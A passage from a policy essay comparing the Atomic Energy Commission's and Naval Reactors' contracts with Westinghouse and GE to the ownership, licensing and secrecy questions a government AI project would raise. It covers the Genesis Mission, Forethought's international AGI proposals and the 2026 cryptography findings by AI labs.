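The AEC's contracts gave the government no share in what Westinghouse or GE later earned from reactors. The AEC also let American companies use its patents without paying royalties, and the income from Shippingport's steam was small compared with the cost of the plant. The public benefited instead from the Navy's ships and from nuclear plants, which have supplied close to a fifth of the country's electricity for decades. Utilities that bought turnkey plants also benefited because GE and Westinghouse sold them at a large loss, although customers of later plants paid heavily for overruns.

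In October 2025 the government negotiated a direct financial interest in Westinghouse for the first time. Brookfield and Cameco signed a binding term sheet with the US Department of Commerce, under which the government would arrange financing and help with permits for new Westinghouse reactors worth at least $80 billion. In return, Cameco announced, the government would receive a "participation interest" on these terms:

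- The interest vests, or takes effect, only once the government has made a final investment decision and signed definitive agreements to complete new Westinghouse reactors in the United States worth at least $80 billion.
- After that, the government receives 20 percent of the cash Westinghouse pays out to its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion, counted from when the interest was granted.
- If the interest has vested by January 2029 and Westinghouse is expected to be worth at least $30 billion on the stock market, the government can require an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares to the public.
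- In that case the interest turns into a five-year warrant, a right to buy shares. It covers 20 percent of the company's market value after subtracting $17.5 billion.

If Westinghouse paid out $20 billion, the government would get 20 percent of the amount above $17.5 billion, or $500 million. If it went public at $30 billion, the warrant would cover shares worth $2.5 billion, about 8 percent of the company. The government gets nothing below $17.5 billion, which is more than twice what the company was worth in 2023, so the present owners keep all of the gain up to that point.

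The government thus gets a share of the profits if its help makes the company much more valuable. The AEC never asked for such a share in the 1950s. But the new interest is payment for new help and does not compensate taxpayers for the work at Bettis or Shippingport. The current owners bought the business long after that work and never received the earlier help directly.

The interest had apparently not vested by late October 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Cameco cheers US$17.5-billion conditional loan package for new U.S. reactors* (2026) reported that the Department of Energy had announced the package in June to speed up new reactors. The loan amount matches the threshold for the government's share, but the two are unrelated. At the end of July, Cameco still listed the reactors planned under the 2025 partnership, up to ten of them, as potential projects without a final investment decision.

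The largest step since then is a $120 billion framework with South Korea for eight reactors in the United States, six from Westinghouse and two of a Korean design (World Nuclear News, *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units*, 2026). The Korean reactor descends from one by Combustion Engineering, so both types go back to companies that worked for Rickover. The two governments agreed to cooperate on a $10 billion advance payment by the end of the year, mostly for equipment that takes a long time to make, according to nuclear-news' *USD120 billion framework nuclear agreement* (2026). They had yet to settle sites, schedules and commercial terms. Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Korean government is negotiating to fund Westinghouse nuclear plants in the U.S* (2026) calls the framework non-binding. Such a framework does not meet the condition for vesting, though contracts that grow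 out of it might.

Westinghouse's owners are preparing their own IPO. The company announced on 31 July 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission, without a price or number of shares. The IPO had not yet taken place by 22 October, when the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Westinghouse is adding more fuel to a nuclear revival ahead of IPO* (2026) reported plans for a $1 billion fuel factory in South Carolina. Cameco's 2025 announcement explains how the government's interest becomes a warrant in an IPO that the government requires, but not what happens if the owners sell shares before the interest has vested.

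## How far the naval case applies to AI companies working on a public project

Unlike Westinghouse and General Electric, which had no reactors to sell when the government hired them, the leading AI companies already sell models, which they developed mostly with private money. A government that wanted its own AI project would probably still have to hire them, and it would have to decide, as the AEC did, which products a contractor may sell after learning to make them at public expense.

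### Proposals that use companies as contractors

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the recommendation and considers a project under direct government control. It mentions the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some power to compel private companies, as a possible legal basis. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted that the leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a government-led effort, but they had not done so by December 2026.

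*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes some commercial terms. The project would have nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models and all other intellectual property. To let a company commercialize them, the members would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, but it could not let an American company commercialize them unless at least five other founders agreed.

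Companies could buy non-voting shares in this project and receive part of its profits. Member countries would also stop anyone from training a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval. Rickover never had that kind of power over a contractor's commercial business. The plan's author expects to be wrong about many of the specifics.

The plan borrows from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an American company called COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies competitively to develop the satellites. Members got free access to all the inventions and technical data. They also got contracts in proportion to their investment, but only when their companies' price and quality were competitive. American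 arms-export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite systems.

Intelsat also influenced which satellite technology was adopted. AT&T had been planning a network of medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and suited the rich countries where most calls were made. The government wanted to reach developing countries and pushed successfully for satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. At Shippingport, by contrast, the AEC had built a civilian plant around a reactor design that began with the Navy's needs.

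Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers another arrangement, in which a single project lets many companies fine-tune its models (adapt them with further training) and compete to sell access to them. The paper argues that this probably would not be enough. It concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and whoever ran it could later withdraw the other companies' access.

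The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to keep AGI development in shareholder-owned companies, with assurances and assistance from governments. He thinks the present situation roughly fits this model and that resisting nationalization could be important.

### What the Genesis Mission has settled so far

The United States has a real program to compare with these plans. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs the program, and its aims are narrower than AGI. The department is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train models for particular fields of science, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research.

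The order leaves the commercial terms to the Energy Secretary, who must set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" of what the program produces, including discoveries from experiments that an AI directs. He must also draw up standard agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners. Neither task has a deadline, though many others in the order have deadlines of 60 to 270 days. The order does not reserve a share of any revenue for the government or require licenses for competitors. It does require partnerships to "maximize public benefit", but supporters of free commercial use and supporters of open licensing could both claim that their approach does this.

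The Secretary must report to the president every year on the program's partnerships, including any commercialization. The first report was due by 24 November 2026. The order does not require him to publish it.

Since then, much of the support has gone from the companies to the government. *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026) describes an arrangement in which companies contribute in the hope of future revenue. By October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were putting $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into a Genesis consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The same day, the department announced $159 million in new project awards, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). The companies'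 contribution was about fifteen times as large, though credits may well cost a company less than their stated value, and the awards were only the latest round.

The Genesis Mission had 297 projects after a year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its first foreign partner was Japan, in a deal described in the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. The department's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) claims "billions in public-private partnerships". These figures don't show who will own what the companies and the laboratories produce together, so it is too early to say whether Genesis will follow the AEC's example.

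Gwilym Price took on Bettis for a small fee because he wanted Westinghouse to be ready for a civilian market. AI companies have a similar motive for working on a public project. A company that lends its models to government scientists can learn where the models fail, which is useful to it even without rights to any discovery.

The Hamiltonian Journal has criticized Genesis as a scientific platform for government laboratories that has no way to integrate what private companies do best, such as commercial innovation and building models at scale. The consortium partly addresses this criticism. But giving scientists access to a commercial model is very different from hiring a company to train a leading model for the government, and only the second arrangement would closely resemble Bettis.

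### A hypothetical contract

Suppose the Department of Energy pays an AI company $3 billion to train a model that plans and interprets experiments on new materials. The company starts from the general model it already sells and trains it further on government data. The contract has the same terms Bechtel accepted for the naval laboratories in 2008.

| What the work produces | Naval-style rule | Could the government enforce it? |
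|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The government owns them and keeps them on its own computers | Mostly |
| Training methods | The company uses them only for the contract, unless the government approves | Barely |
| Data | It stays on government systems and serves only the project | Yes for the files, but not for what a model has learned from them |
| Skilled staff | The government approves senior appointments and has a say in transfers | Yes for transfers, but not for resignations |
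| Computing facilities | The company does no commercial work on government machines | Yes |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. The government can encrypt the file that holds them and log who opens it. Forethought's international plan would divide the encrypted weights among the founding countries, so that no country could use them alone. But someone with access to the finished model could train another model on its answers to many questions, which is called distillation. The government would therefore have to control who could use the model as well as who could copy it.

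Ownership of the weights is a harder problem, because the public model is the company's commercial model with extra training. The AEC owned whatever its contractors "made or conceived" under their contracts, but nobody can divide the weights into an old part and a new part. If the government owned all the weights and licensed them to a competitor, the competitor would get most of the company's existing product. The company would refuse such terms or charge a great deal. The government could instead pay to train a model from scratch, but this would cost more and the model might be worse.

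Training methods are the easiest thing to carry from the public project into a company's commercial work. A method may be just a better order in which to present the data, which an engineer can explain over lunch. The AEC found out about many inventions because companies applied for patents and had to state under oath where the ideas came from. A company that keeps a method secret and uses it only in its own data center never has to make such a statement. Inspectors could compare the project's code with the company's commercial code, but they would need access to the commercial business, which Rickover never had at GE. Even with that access, the company could say, perhaps truthfully, that its commercial researchers had found the same method themselves.

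The incentive to pass discoveries to commercial staff would also be large. Suppose the project finds a way to cut the computing cost of training by 20 percent. A company that spends $5 billion a year on training would save $1 billion a year once its commercial staff knew the method. At the rate Bechtel earned under its 2008 contract, about 0.7 percent, the company's fee for the whole project would be about $21 million, so the threat of losing it would not deter the company.

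Defense contracts often leave knowledge of how to make the equipment with the manufacturer. By law the Pentagon has broad rights to the data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train people to use it, but those rights do not cover detailed manufacturing or process data. A similar clause in a contract for a public AI project would give the government a working model, but the knowledge of how to make the next one would stay with the company.

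The department can protect government data before training by keeping the files on its own machines, and the Genesis order already calls for strict rules on access. Once a model has learned from the files, removing their influence is difficult. The project would also create new data, such as scientists' corrections of the model's mistakes. A contract that protected only the original files would let the company use these corrections to improve its commercial product.

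Under the naval rules, the government can object when the company moves an engineer to a commercial team, but it cannot stop an engineer from leaving the company. Many leading AI researchers work in California, where the law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. AI agents may do part of the work, and keeping the project separate from commercial work could be easier with them than with people, because the company can delete an agent's records of a project. Deletion would not be enough if the company had already trained another model on those records.

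Computing facilities are the simplest case if the government owns them, because it can meter their use. If the project instead rents space in the company's data centers, public money may help pay for capacity that the company later uses for its own customers. Rickover accepted a similar arrangement when he made core manufacturers build their own factories, because he could then move orders to another manufacturer.

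### Where AI differs from reactors

In the early 1950s the government had a strong position because companies had no other way into the reactor business, but AI companies can refuse a government contract and keep selling to other customers. Forethought's Intelsat study notes that nearly all the specialized chips used for AI are also in private hands. A limit on large training runs, as in Forethought's later plan, is the closest equivalent to the AEC's control of uranium, and it would need a new law or treaty.

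The government also lacks people with AI expertise. Charles Yang's *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy* credits much of the Navy's success to an office with the technical competence and authority to oversee the work. Rickover's engineers could argue with Westinghouse about a steam generator, and were sometimes right. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that the most prominent AI researchers have mostly gone to a few commercial labs. An official who cannot tell a good training method from a bad one cannot judge whether the company is keeping its best methods for itself. But the AEC also had almost no reactor experts of its own in 1947, and Rickover built up his staff within a few years.

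Knowledge also moves faster in AI than it did in reactor work. About five years passed between Rickover's 1955 decision on uranium dioxide fuel and the first large commercial plants, because it took time to learn to manufacture the fuel and to build the plants. An AI company can copy a model's weights in hours or days and use a new training method in its next run.

AI's faster pace matters for any rule that opens the results to competitors. The AEC had years to hold seminars and publish reports on Shippingport before many private plants were running. A competitor that received an AI method a year late might find the contractor had already used it in several products.

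A submarine reactor needed a lot of work before a utility could use anything like it, as the cost of developing Shippingport showed. An AI company may be able to sell much the same general model to the government and to a bank, changing little more than the instructions and the limits on what users can do with it.

But this is less true of the models Genesis is meant to produce. A model that predicts how alloys behave inside a reactor has few possible customers, and the government might not allow the sale of a model trained on classified data. So the more general the public model is, the more fully the contract has to cover its commercial use. A training method discovered on a narrow model, however, may work just as well on a general one.

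An AI company would probably gain a reputation from public work much as reactor companies did in the 1950s. If it trained the government's model, it could tell other customers so, just as Westinghouse could point to Shippingport. A publicity clause like Bechtel's would limit its advertising, but customers would still know who had won the contract.

### Free commercial use

The simplest policy is to let the company use everything it learns. The best argument for this is that the government would then get the company's best people and methods. If engineers know that an idea can never go into the company's main product, they and their managers have a good reason to work on something else. This policy also avoids a ban on reusing training methods, which officials could hardly enforce. The public would benefit through better products, as it did from nuclear electricity. Bostrom's preference for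 shareholder-owned companies also supports this policy.

The main objection is that taxpayers would pay to strengthen one company against its competitors. Representative Holifield raised a similar objection about reactor contractors in the 1960s. His concern applies more strongly to AI, because the contractor can use the results almost immediately and a better model may help its owner develop the next one. An early public contract could also contribute to lock-in if it gave one company's approach a lead before anyone had compared it with others.

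This objection is more serious when the government pays. It is weak for Genesis so far, because the companies are contributing tools and credits worth billions, but strong for the $3 billion contract, unless the government also gets something like the share of profits it negotiated with Westinghouse's owners in 2025.

### Separate staff and facilities

The government could instead require the company to run the project as a separate organization, with its own people, buildings and computers. The naval laboratories show that this arrangement can last for decades. It makes it harder for managers to take engineers from the public work for a commercial product, which was Rickover's complaint about GE. Officials can also check much of the separation from badge records and computer logs, without tracing where ideas went.

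Separating the public project from an AI company's commercial work removes much of the reason for hiring the company. Bechtel could run Bettis with little help from its other divisions because the laboratory had the expertise. An AI company's expertise is mostly in its commercial teams, which keep improving their models while the public project is under way. A separate project would fall behind unless it kept getting new methods from those teams.

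The contract could allow methods to enter the project but not leave it. The people who brought them would then have to stay, and the company would be unlikely to send its best researchers if it could not have them back. The naval program had a related problem, because the tight control that kept its work on course also made the results less useful to the AEC's other reactor projects.

Security is an uncertain advantage of a separate government facility. Forethought's paper on a single Western project points out that combining projects leaves fewer systems to defend but gives a foreign government more reason to attack the remaining project. A separate facility might likewise be better protected than a commercial lab but also a more attractive target.

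### Public ownership with open licenses

Under the third policy, the government owns the results and licenses them to any qualified company. The AEC did this with its patents, but competitors still lacked the leading companies' experience, suppliers and reputation.

The best argument for open licensing is that it could work better for AI than it did for reactors. A company with a license to a coolant pump patent still had to learn to make the pump, but a company given a model's weights could run the model as soon as it had the computers. Many companies could adapt the model and compete to sell access, as Forethought suggests, without repeating the original training. Intelsat's members had similar access to inventions and data, but using them to build satellites took more work than running a model would.

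The main objection is that each additional holder of the weights makes theft or misuse more likely, and nobody can recall a copy. Forethought's Intelsat study leaves open how a project could share useful technology widely while restricting the dangerous part. The government could keep the weights and let companies use the model on government computers. This would be safer, but the companies would depend on whoever ran those computers and on its promise not to favor anyone.

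Companies might also bring less to such a project, since their competitors would receive whatever they contributed. The contract could exempt methods a company already had, but then the licenses would cover less of what a competitor needed.

Some advocates of "public AI" want to go further, with public ownership of computing, data and models, and utility-style regulation of the private industry. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asks what would stop AI development from moving to countries without such rules. His concern applies mainly to the regulation. Licensing a government-funded model does not by itself give a private company a reason to leave, though a requirement to license its own models might.

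### The cryptography findings of 2026

These policies all apply to results from a public project, but in 2026 some of the most sensitive results came from companies working on their own models. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

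VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private discussions began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of breaking encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work from companies that handle their own security.

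Accounts of the pause differ. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had stopped. Reuters' sources said all three had (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, carried by The Jerusalem Post). They said Google's research had nearly stopped in November and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The joint statement does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

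The NSA is now considering broader rules, according to the same Reuters report. Under these rules, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government has often required clearances for people working on its own contracts but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

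The AEC could require clearances for reactor work because the atomic energy laws restricted access to secret reactor data, even at companies' own facilities. It is unclear whether any similar law covers the cryptography findings. The AI companies produced those findings with their own staff and computers, and apparently no public contract gave the NSA rights to them.

Critics doubt that such control is possible or wise. The headline of *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that major companies and independent experts think the controls would harm national security. Defenders can't replace a vulnerable system until they know about its weakness, and a foreign lab may find that weakness anyway. The last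 comparable American effort, in the 1990s, failed to impose controls on the use and export of many encryption programs.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide who sees the results and when. His support, and the pauses, show that the government can considerably influence AI companies without owning anything they use. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

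Cryptography may be a special case, though. The NSA has worked on codes for decades and has its own experts, so it can judge a finding much as Naval Reactors could judge a reactor design. An agency without comparable experience would find it harder to oversee a company's work on training methods or biology.

Selling AI models creates a further difficulty, because a customer might be able to use a model to find the same weakness that the company had agreed to keep secret. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore adding safeguards to the models they sell, as well as restricting access to the weaknesses they have already found. Westinghouse did not have this problem, because a utility that bought one of its reactors in 1960 could not use it to work out the design of a submarine core.
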